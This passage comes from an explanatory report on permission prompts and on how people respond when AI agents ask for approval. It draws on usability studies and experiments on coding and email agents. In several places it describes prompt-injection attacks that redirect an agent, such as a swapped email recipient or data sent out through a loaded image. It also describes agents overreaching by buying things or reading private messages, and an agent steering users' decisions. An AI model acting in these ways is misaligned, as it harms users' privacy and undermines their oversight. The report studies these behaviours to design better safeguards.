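Number matching works because it ties the approval to something the person is doing. Adding the same number to an agent's approval prompt would gain little, because the user did start the session and would see the number on the screen. A closer equivalent would be to have the user type the recipient's address without seeing the one the agent chose. If a hidden instruction had replaced the user's sister with a stranger, the two addresses wouldn't match. That might be worth the trouble before an agent emails a bank statement, but hardly before every message. It also wouldn't help with reading, since someone who asks an agent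 to find an email usually can't say in advance which messages it should open.

### A record of the decision

Even when a permission prompt doesn't block an action, a record of it can help establish what happened. Administrator protection can log each request for higher rights, including which user triggered it, which program made it, whether the user approved it and how they authenticated, such as with a password or PIN. An organisation could use these records to trace an unwanted change to a particular approval.

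Such records would have been useful in the disputes about Meta's agent Muse. A reliable log of what Matt Robb had agreed to, with the wording he saw, could have shown whether his agreement covered giving buyers his address. In Jason Aten's case, the log would also have needed to record how Muse read his messages.

Agents complicate these records because the same computer may act for both a person and an agent. In the August 2026 Windows update, Microsoft began testing a way to give an agent's programs an identifier. Windows protects the identifier, passes it on to any program the agent starts, and includes it when the agent signs in through Windows' account service. An investigator could then tell more easily whether the agent or its user had opened an account.

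Reading the log in Administrator protection takes tools meant for technicians, so the log would do little for most people at home. A logged click also doesn't show that the user understood the request. Records help less when the leaked information can't be replaced. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a military plan, which its owners can replace if they learn that someone has seen it. Someone whose mailbox leaks can change the passwords in it, but they can't replace their medical history.

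### When ignoring a warning makes sense

All five benefits take up users' time. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible decision. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it, usually every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

In one of his calculations, an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours dealing with it. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year each, or just under one second a day. A precaution that takes each user longer than that each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

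More generally, Herley proposed that advice is worth following only if

cost of the effort < Δp × H

where Δp is the reduction in a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim. He thought security experts usually ignored the left side and exaggerated the right by describing the worst case.

An agent that exposes a whole mailbox could do far more than 10 hours' harm. The mailbox may contain years of private correspondence, and because many websites send password resets by email, someone who can read it can also get into other accounts. Banks covered most of the fraud losses that Herley discussed, but nobody can reimburse a person for lost privacy. Some of the harm also falls on the people who wrote the messages, so a user could sensibly decide that a prompt wasn't worth their own time even though it was worth it for everyone affected.

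How much this changes the answer depends on the kind of permission. As an invented example, suppose prompts reduce the yearly chance of a serious leak by one percentage point.

| Kind of prompt | Time it takes in a year | Harm per leak that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| One access permission, taking a minute | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 20 action approvals a day, at five seconds each | About 10 hours | About 1,000 hours |

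Someone whose mailbox leaks could easily lose 100 minutes. Some people might lose the equivalent of 1,000 hours, but that is much harder to claim for the average user. Herley's argument is therefore a serious objection to making users approve every step an agent takes, but a weak objection to asking them once before the agent can read their email.

Herley would still object that the whole-mailbox leak is a worst case. The formula uses the actual chance of such a leak, which nobody has measured. And if users approve everything, Δp is zero for the part of the benefit that comes from their choices, so raising H doesn't increase that part.

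His example was the warning that browsers show when they can't verify a website's identity. People saw it fairly often, but he found no evidence that it had ever saved anyone from harm. Most scam sites avoided the warning by not using the kind of connection that triggers it. An attacker who steals data from an agent through an automatically loaded image likewise avoids the prompt for sending email.

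### Apple asks again about the screen

In 2024 Apple tried asking people repeatedly about a permission they had already granted. A test version of macOS Sequoia showed a reminder once a week, and again after each restart, to people using an app that could record the screen. 9to5Mac's *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps* (2024) quoted its warning that the app might collect information from any other open app. Users could keep allowing access or open the settings to change it.

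There is a good case for such a reminder, because people forget what they have allowed, and a controlling partner with access to someone's Mac could install a program to watch the screen. The owner could notice the program by its unfamiliar name without reading the warning closely.

People had chosen most of the apps themselves and used them all the time, including screenshot tools and the meeting app Zoom. Someone with five of them would have had to answer at least 260 reminders a year. 9to5Mac called Mac users' reaction an "uproar". Before releasing the new system that autumn, Apple cut the reminders to once a month and dropped the ones that appeared after a restart.

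Developers had also found that they could do little about the reminders. Bartender, an app that tidies the icons at the top of the screen, needed permission to record the screen, as did tools that identify the colour of a spot on it. Apple had a special authorisation that might have exempted an app, but hadn't explained how to get it. Under UAC, a developer could usually stop the prompts by changing where a program saved its settings, but Bartender's developer had no smaller permission to request. Annoying Bartender's users could therefore do little except make them resent the prompt. The folder requests that Apple added to its macOS 27.3 test version in 2026 at least give developers a way to ask for less.

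## Do people read permission requests, and do they keep reading them?

Most people don't read permission requests closely, and pay less attention each time a request reappears. But most people do turn back when their browser warns them that a website is dangerous. Researchers studied both kinds of message for years before AI agents existed, and the differences between them help explain when a prompt works.

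### What people noticed before installing an app

Until 2015, Android asked for permission only when someone was about to install an app. It listed everything the app could access, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and then met 25 others. Those 25 used their own phones and believed the study was about how people choose apps.

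The researchers asked these 25 people to install a coupon app and then describe the last page they had seen before the installation. Of the 24 who had installed an app without help before, four had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten didn't know the list existed. In the survey, a similar share of respondents, 17.5%, said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app.

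Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it. "I just stopped doing that," one said. Another participant had once worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped caring. At the time, about 90% of apps showed at least one permission.

Few people understood the list. Felt and colleagues asked 302 of the survey respondents three multiple-choice questions each about what specific permissions allowed, and eight people got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, and about half the answers included at least one correct choice. But some mistakes were serious. Nearly four in ten of those who answered a question about the permission to read text messages thought it also covered email.

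People also struggled to work out what an app couldn't do. Each of the 25 looked through the permissions of an app they already used and said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine were right, which is no better than guessing. One who got it wrong had some experience writing Android apps. To rule out texting, a person has to know that Android has a separate permission for it and notice that the permission is missing from the list.

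In the survey, 57% said they had decided against an app at least once because of its permissions, though people tend to exaggerate their caution in surveys. When the researchers asked the 25 for details, five could give them. Two of those five had done badly on the test of understanding, and one couldn't describe a single permission correctly, so a refusal can protect someone who has misread the request. Six of the 25 had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles, so a few careful readers may be able to warn everyone else about an app.

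### A habit learned from other dialogs

Two of the people Felt and colleagues interviewed knew they were accepting something on the permissions page, but took it for legal terms, which they never read. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept*, found signs of the same reflex when they showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The dialog had twelve versions, which differed in features such as the politeness of the request and the button text. The more it resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. Polite requests and buttons that made the choice sound voluntary lowered the acceptance rate, although psychologists have usually found that politeness makes people more willing to agree.

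Böhme and Köpsell think people pick up the habit of accepting dialogs without reading them from licence agreements. Anyone who wants to use a program has to accept its licence, so there is little point in reading it, and people then treat similar-looking dialogs the same way. The researchers judged how much thought participants had given to their answers by how quickly they responded and whether they opened the online help. These signs are indirect, since a quick answer can come from someone who made up their mind long ago. Still, the participants had all chosen to use a privacy tool, so they probably cared more than most people about what they were agreeing to.

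If habits spread from one dialog to another, a company that shows pointless dialogs also makes people less likely to read everyone else's. Böhme and Grossklags make this argument in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*. They treat attention as a scarce resource and say that each false alarm or unnecessary request uses up some that other warnings need. The company suffers little of the harm, so it has little reason to show fewer dialogs. An agent's maker might add a prompt mainly to avoid blame, and its users would then be slightly less likely to read the next prompt from macOS or their bank.

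### What repetition does to attention

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues tried to observe habituation directly in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). They used fMRI to measure people's brain activity while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further after that.

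This doesn't prove that people stopped reading, because the brain generally responds less to a picture it has already processed. Someone who recognises a dialog may need only a glance to answer it properly, but they might not notice an important change.

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested whether people would notice a change in a dialog they had answered many times. They asked 878 people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, Mechanical Turk, to answer as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. At first, only the "Yes" button worked, and one line of the dialog counted how many copies the person had answered. Halfway through, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. Only 14% of the people who saw a plain dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared. In a separate group,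 the line changed after just 22 copies and 13% did so, which suggests the habit had formed quickly.

The experiment encouraged people to rush, and anyone who missed the instruction lost only a few minutes. Participants might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. But a long session with an agent could be quite similar, with dozens of near-identical dialogs that the user should approve before one they should refuse.

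Most warnings are further apart than this, which gives attention time to recover. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings partly recovered from one day to the next but still declined over the week. Vance and colleagues explain this as a kind of learning in which the brain compares each warning with its memory of earlier ones and responds less when they match. In their account, a night without warnings weakens that memory but doesn't erase it.

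A scanner can't show what people would do on their own phones, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps. People heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed. These conditions are closer to real use than 22 dialogs in a row, and the result was similar. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, had already concluded from a five-day scanning study that single-session experiments are a fair guide to habituation over several days.

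The same researchers tried to slow the decline by changing how a warning looked each time. In the 2018 study, it might have a symbol or a red background, or wobble or grow as it appeared. Attention fell more slowly with these warnings, and in the field experiment people still heeded them at a high rate after three weeks. *From Warning to Wallpaper*, a related article, tested the idea on 25 people in a scanner.

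Three weeks is short compared with the years people keep a phone, and users could get used to the changes too. Changing the dialog's appearance also makes a fake harder to spot, because the real one has no fixed look. A red background draws attention to the dialog but gives people no more information about the request.

### Do the answers match what people want?

In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) investigated whether people can be happy with the result of permission requests without reading them. They modified the software on 36 people's phones to record when apps used protected data, collected 27 million data points (an average of 750,000 per person), and then interviewed the participants. At least 80% of participants would have liked to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests.

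The participants had agreed to these permissions when they installed the apps, but they objected to some of the ways the apps used them, particularly the unexpected ones. No phone could ask about all 750,000 events. Wijesekera and colleagues write that if a phone asks too often about harmless things, people may start to approve everything, but if it asks too rarely, apps will do things that people would have refused.

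In 2015 Android began asking for permission when an app first needed a type of data, and people could refuse and still use the app. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) studied these prompts in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*. The 1,719 participants, from ten countries and regions, installed an app that recorded their decisions for 30 days and asked for their reasons. They were more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected. When an app gave a reason for its request, they denied it about half as often.

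Participants responded differently to expected and unexpected requests, which is good evidence that many people think about these prompts, at least enough to notice when a request seems odd. The result may overstate how careful people usually are, because the participants knew that researchers were interested in their decisions. A clear explanation can correct a misunderstanding, but the app's developer writes it, and a dishonest developer can write a reassuring one.

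People find it easier to notice an odd request than to know what it covers. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better* combined the settings of 4,636 Android users with 20 interviews and surveys of 1,559 people. It found that only a very small percentage could work out the scope of the permissions from the information Android gave them. Felt and colleagues had found a problem with understanding in 2011, and asking at a better moment had not solved it.

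The answer to a permission request also covers later uses that the person may not expect. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* found that people expect an app to use their data after they press a related button, but not later in the background. Someone who lets a map app use their location to plan a route may not realise that they have also allowed it to check where they are that night.

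People can withdraw a permission after granting it. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, followed 132 Android users and found that they mainly did this for apps they rarely used, or for permissions that an app didn't need for its main purpose. People would probably not withdraw permissions from an assistant they use every day, although it has more opportunities than most apps to read their data.

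### When most people heed a warning

Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) tested whether users ignored almost every warning, as many security experts then believed. It examined 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed during ordinary use, mostly in May and June 2013. Each warning filled the page and let the user leave or continue to the website. The table shows how often people continued.

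| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings about malicious software and fake sites. They were usually right to do so, because the list of dangerous sites that both browsers used contained very few mistakes. The data came from people who had agreed to share statistics with their browser's maker. Akhawe and Felt thought these volunteers might worry less about privacy than other users and ignore more warnings. If so, users overall would ignore a smaller share of warnings than the volunteers did.

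Herley thought people had good reason to ignore the identity warning. It can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the website's owner has just set something up badly. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research that found such mistakes on 20% of the thousand most popular sites with secure connections. A person who sees the warning on a familiar site and continues without harm learns that it doesn't mean much.

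Chrome users were most likely to continue past an identity warning when the browser didn't recognise the organisation vouching for the site. This was also the most common cause, accounting for 56% of identity warnings, and people continued past 82% of them. Expired certificates caused 18% of the warnings, and people continued past 57% of those. About half of those who continued past the more common warning did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. This fits the idea that people tire of warnings they see often, though they may also have had better reasons to trust some of the sites.

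The gap between Chrome and Firefox is harder to explain. Firefox's identity warning had a picture of a police officer and used the word "untrusted" in its title, which may have deterred people from continuing. The two browsers also counted differently. Firefox normally remembered when someone had accepted a site and didn't warn them again, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. If someone refused one faulty site and visited another nine times, Chrome would record that they had ignored nine warnings out of ten, and Firefox one out of two. Chrome also blocked certain important sites completely when it couldn't confirm their identity. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap, because people might have heeded those warnings even if they'd had the choice.

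Extra clicks seemed to make little difference. Chrome required two clicks to get past a warning about malicious software and Firefox required one, yet more people continued in Chrome. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks to get past, and about 85% of the people who reached the third went ahead. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as they need to. Apple's new series of confirmations for Full Disk Access could have the same weakness, although each button appears next to a different type of data. Links to more information didn't help much either, since people clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings.

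Nine in ten people heeded these warnings, but we can't assume that the same share would refuse a harmful permission request. A browser with a list of dangerous sites can warn users and advise them to leave. When an app requests access to the user's email, the operating system usually can't determine whether the app is dangerous, so it has to leave the judgement to the user.

### Making people look at the right line

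A dialog could instead force people to look at the detail that matters. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game required Microsoft's Silverlight software, and the installation dialog named the publisher either correctly or as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra "i" and zeros in place of the o's. With an ordinary dialog, 63% of people installed the software when the publisher's name was correct and 61% did when it was fake, so hardly anyone acted on the difference.

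The more effective designs disabled the install button until the person had waited, dragged the mouse across the publisher's name or typed it. In one version, a yellow highlight moved from the button to the name during a five-second wait. About 60% of people still installed the genuine software, but only 31% installed the fake. The prompt stopped many of the dangerous installations and few of the safe ones, as a good prompt should.

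Seeing the name didn't always change the decision. When people had to type it, 31 of 96 still installed the fake software, and 23 of them could pick out the false name afterwards. People who noticed the misspelling but continued often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

In another experiment, the game's dialog requested permission either to store a cookie, which is harmless, or to access "all files and folders" on the computer.

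| Dialog | Allowed the cookie | Allowed access to all files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 of 82 (57%) | 41 of 81 (51%) |
| Highlight and five-second wait | 13 of 36 (36%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |
| Highlight and ten-second wait | 8 of 34 (24%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| Typing the name of the permission | 7 of 30 (23%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |

With the ordinary dialog, half the participants let an online game read everything on their computer. Of those 41 people, 34 couldn't identify afterwards what they had allowed. The other designs greatly reduced this number, but they also led many people to refuse the harmless cookie. The longer wait seems to have discouraged people without helping them tell the two requests apart. The groups were small. Only typing helped people tell the requests apart significantly better than the ordinary dialog did, and only when the researchers excluded people who knew what they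 were allowing. For file access, this is weak evidence that forcing people to pay attention improves their choices, and stronger evidence that a sufficiently annoying dialog makes them grant fewer permissions of every kind.

Forced attention held up well under repetition. In the experiment with the changing instruction, between 44% and 74% of people noticed the change at once if the dialog made them wait, drag or type, compared with 14% for the ordinary dialog. Black and yellow lettering like a road sign's had worked quite well on people who saw it once, but after many repetitions it did hardly better than the ordinary dialog. Forcing attention takes time, though. Dragging the mouse still added three or four seconds to each dialog after people had learned how. That is reasonable for a request someone sees once a year, but at 100 requests a day it would add five minutes or more. Some people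 may also have noticed the instruction to press "No" because they were annoyed and looking for a way out.

### Why some prompts work, and what an agent changes

People were most likely to heed a message when it was rare, seldom wrong, and clear about the consequence, and when they could easily back out. The malware warnings had most of these advantages at once, so the field data can't show how much each one contributed. The experiments help separate the effects of some of them.

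Rarity is the explanation with the best experimental support. Besides the brain scans and the three-week field experiment, Vance and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed a change to about a third. But rarity can't explain everything. During the month that Akhawe and Felt studied, Chrome installations with at least one identity warning showed an average of 3.7 of them, and those with at least one malicious-software warning showed an average of 2.8. That difference is small compared with the difference in how often people continued, which was 70% for identity warnings and 23% for malicious-software warnings.

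False alarms are a more likely reason for that gap, and an agent that asks before every action will produce many of them. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a week and one is harmful. A user who approves them all will be right 99.5% of the time, and each correct approval will make the next request seem less worth reading. Someone who obeys every malware warning is also nearly always right, but that habit protects them. A one-time access permission doesn't create this problem by itself.

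The evidence for stating consequences clearly is less direct, because no study here changed only the description of the risk. Felt and colleagues recommended the practice after finding that people could understand every word of a permission and still not know what might go wrong. Microsoft's lab results for User Account Control also suggest that wording affects understanding. An agent can describe a single action clearly by naming the file it would send and the recipient, but it can't do the same for mailbox access because nobody can foresee how that access will later be used.

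People also need a way to say no without losing much. Someone who leaves a dangerous website can usually find what they wanted elsewhere, but anyone who rejected a permission on an early Android phone had to do without the app. Refusing an agent's permission request often means abandoning a task the user just asked for. An agent could make refusal easier by offering to save a message as a draft when the user doesn't want to send it.

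An agent also weakens two of the cues people relied on in the earlier studies. Android users were more suspicious of requests they didn't expect, but an agent usually asks while it is working on something the user requested. If it asks to open the mailbox while looking for a flight confirmation, the request seems natural, even if a hidden instruction in an email has already changed what the agent will do next. People also learned about apps from reviews. If a reviewer reports that a flashlight app asks for contacts, that is true for everyone who installs the same version. But an agent's behaviour depends on each user's instructions and data, so another person's good experience is a less reliable guide.

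Explanations also become riskier with agents. Android users denied about half as many requests when the app gave a reason, and an agent can write a fluent reason for every request. The reason may be accurate and help the user decide, but if the model has misunderstood the task, its reason may contain the same mistake, and if it is following an attacker's instructions, the attacker may have influenced the reason. A prompt is safer if software outside the model fills in the important facts, such as the recipient's address and the file names.

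## How do people respond when an AI agent asks for approval?

People who use coding agents approve almost every request. When Anthropic showed 1,053 testers a clearly dangerous request, most approved it. In a smaller study, people outside the software industry refused more than half of an agent's unrequested actions when it asked about each one in everyday language. Much less is known about how people respond to requests to read private data, which made up only two of the 18 actions in the smaller study.

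### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the larger experiment. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, normally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and published the experiment to support that decision.

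A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for it, so their own projects were never at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

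The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the other figures in this table are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

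The testers added almost nothing as a second check on auto mode. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, they caught six, or about 5%. If either auto mode or the testers could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode stopped alone.

People also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Research on habituation would predict the decline in people's refusals, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command would appear. If it didn't, the people who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early. For example, people who approve prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, so they could be overrepresented in the late results.

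Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it can't explain most of the approvals, because about 83% of testers approved the command early on. They may already have had the habit of clicking "approve." Some may not have understood the command, and Anthropic reports no check on this, such as asking people to judge the same command by itself. Others may have understood it and not cared, because the computer wasn't theirs and refusing might only have delayed the end of a paid session. Herley's argument about ignored warnings applies, since these testers had almost nothing to gain from reading carefully. They knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but it evidently didn't help much.

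Anthropic also had a product to support, since it built the automated reviewer and announced the results along with the decision to make that reviewer the default. Its article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer stopped in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous commands.

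These weaknesses affect the comparison with auto mode more than the finding that most testers approved something they should have refused, which doesn't depend on how auto mode performed. But 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would catch a threat to their own work. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense only if people review better when more is at stake.

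### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier figure, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), was 93%. The company suggests that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish whether they do, because most of the requests may have deserved approval, as with Microsoft's User Account Control.

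Most of what agents do is harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Someone who refused only those actions would approve more than 99%. The comparison is rough, because Claude Code doesn't ask about its safest actions, such as reading a project's files. Still, it shows that a 3% refusal rate could be too low, about right or higher than necessary.

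The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests users should have refused. They knew this in the experiment, where each tester saw one command that they should have refused.

Anthropic also contrasts the prompts with plans. Claude Code can describe how it intends to carry out a task and wait for approval before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, which shows that they don't accept whatever appears on the screen. But people have many reasons to reject a plan that are unrelated to safety. A developer may prefer a different design, or realise on reading the plan that the original request was unclear. Rejecting a plan is also easy, because the work hasn't started and the user can say what to change. A permission prompt for one command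 contains much less for the user to disagree with.

The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that people engage more when a request describes a purpose they can compare with their own. One plan may also replace many decisions about single commands, leaving people more time to consider it. The gap does not measure how much attention people lose when they move from plans to prompts.

Even people who consider an agent's proposal may end up following it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to adopt a policy. At four points the specialists had to choose between two defensible methods. Without their knowledge, a coin flip decided which method the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that method. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared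 with the 50% expected by chance.

Both options in that study were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. But afterwards more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Even when a user reads a plan attentively before approving it, the agent may have determined their decision.

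### How habits change with experience

Approval rates cover only the prompts that people see, and many users have chosen to see fewer. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. The 62% includes both people who once exempted a harmless command and people who turned off every prompt.

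Some users may have allowed more than they realised. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python. Such a program can delete files or send them to a website, so the rule is almost the same as allowing everything. A user may have written it only to stop Claude Code from asking about one small script.

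Anthropic studied how approval habits change with experience among Claude Code users who had signed up since September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

The more experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concluded that people were still overseeing the agent, but by watching and stepping in when something went wrong instead of approving each step.

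This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves every step can refuse at the prompt instead of interrupting, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt to make any correction, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean closer attention. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These categories come from Claude's own classification of the sessions and don't show how many interruptions prevented harm.

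The two groups may also have differed from the start. Someone who has completed 750 sessions within a few months is an unusually heavy user and may always have trusted the agent more. People who disliked it probably stopped using it before reaching that number.

Watching an agent works better for some harms than others. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but the user of an email agent may be too late to stop it sending a message or reading something private. Longer jobs are also harder to watch. On the simplest tasks that Anthropic examined outside Claude Code, 87% of the agents' actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones.

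For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Some interviewees read everything at first. One had been quite concerned about permissions, but stopped caring after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another said that clicking "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. A third had three hours to deliver some work, and described letting the agent generate it and then testing it without reading anything.

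About 77% of the practitioners, however, said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Saving attention for the riskiest requests is sensible if people can recognise them, but most of Anthropic's testers approved the kind of command that should have made them stop. The testers were different people in an artificial setting, so this doesn't prove the practitioners wrong about themselves. Still, the practitioners' descriptions need checking against what they do, as Salerno and colleagues acknowledge. People who volunteer for a survey about agent permissions may also care more about the subject than most developers.

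### An assistant that does more than the user asked

Yan studied people who would be more typical users of an email assistant. On August 4 and 5, 2026, he recruited US residents through an online testing service, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry and paid each participant $10. After he applied his preregistered exclusion rules, 113 people remained.

Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day. The assistant sorted out an inbox and a calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and finished the travel plans in the evening. It attempted 18 actions, including 11 that the day's tasks required, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

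Yan compared three permission designs:

- **Ask every time.** The 34 people in this group allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A model had judged each action beforehand. It let eight of the required actions run and sent the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 people in this group.
- **Standing rules.** The 35 people in this group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

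In Yan's version of automated review, the model never blocked anything, so people made the final decision on every case of overreach in the first two groups.

| | Ask every time | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

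People in the ask-every-time group approved 94% of the required actions but only about 40% of the actions that overreached. Those figures would have been much closer if people had been clicking without reading. So a prompt can work as a last check when people understand it.

Filtering out the safe actions didn't improve people's decisions. The automated-review group saw fewer prompts and spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with about eight seconds in the ask-every-time group, but still blocked slightly less overreach. That difference is small enough to be chance. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so removing eight might not help. A filter could help more in a session with hundreds of prompts.

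Some of the overreach was fairly harmless, and people may have approved it because they wanted it. In the ask-every-time group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach. Yan defined overreach by what the day's tasks required, so it can include actions a user would welcome. For example, someone who approves $12 travel insurance may have decided to buy it.

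### Most people's rule was "ask me"

The people who wrote rules in advance blocked the least overreach, although Yan had expected that such rules might protect people better than repeated prompts. After adjusting for differences between actions, he estimated that their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ask-every-time group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32 points. Their rate was also about 15 points lower than the automated-review group's, but that gap was not statistically significant after he corrected for multiple comparisons.

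Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow", so most rules postponed the decision. When the assistant then asked to do something they hadn't requested, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A rule about spending money covered both the ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they hadn't, so "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass and "never" would have blocked the ride. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants about two examples in each category. Participants often wanted the two treated differently, and in most of those cases they then chose "ask" for the whole category.

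The higher approval rate for the same actions among people with standing rules is harder to explain. Those who would have refused may have already chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to see the prompts, but this can't explain the result for the lounge pass. Of the 35 people in the standing-rules group, 31 saw that prompt and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had all seen it and refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the ask-every-time group.

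Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess because Yan didn't collect their reasons. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach, so a company that judged its permission system by asking customers whether they felt in control would have missed the difference in protection.

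The groups were small, and Yan did not assign everyone at random. When the standing-rules group fell behind in numbers, he recruited more people only for that group. He repeated the analysis with only the randomly assigned participants, 16 of whom had standing rules, and found a similar gap of 25 points between the standing-rules and ask-every-time groups. The study received no ethics review because he had no access to an institutional review board. It involved no real money or data, and participants typically finished in about 11 minutes, so the results are weak evidence of how people would use such rules over months.

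### Why the two catch rates differ so much

In Yan's study, the group asked for approval every time blocked about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. This is surprising because the overreach was often mild and the dangerous commands were supposedly obvious. The studies differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell what caused the gap.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's ask-every-time group |
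|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Number of prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |
| Wording | Computer commands | Plain descriptions, such as "Read your private messages" |
| Possible harm | Damage to a test environment | Imagined loss of money, records or privacy |
| What participants thought they were doing | Taking part in a coding study | Supervising an assistant |

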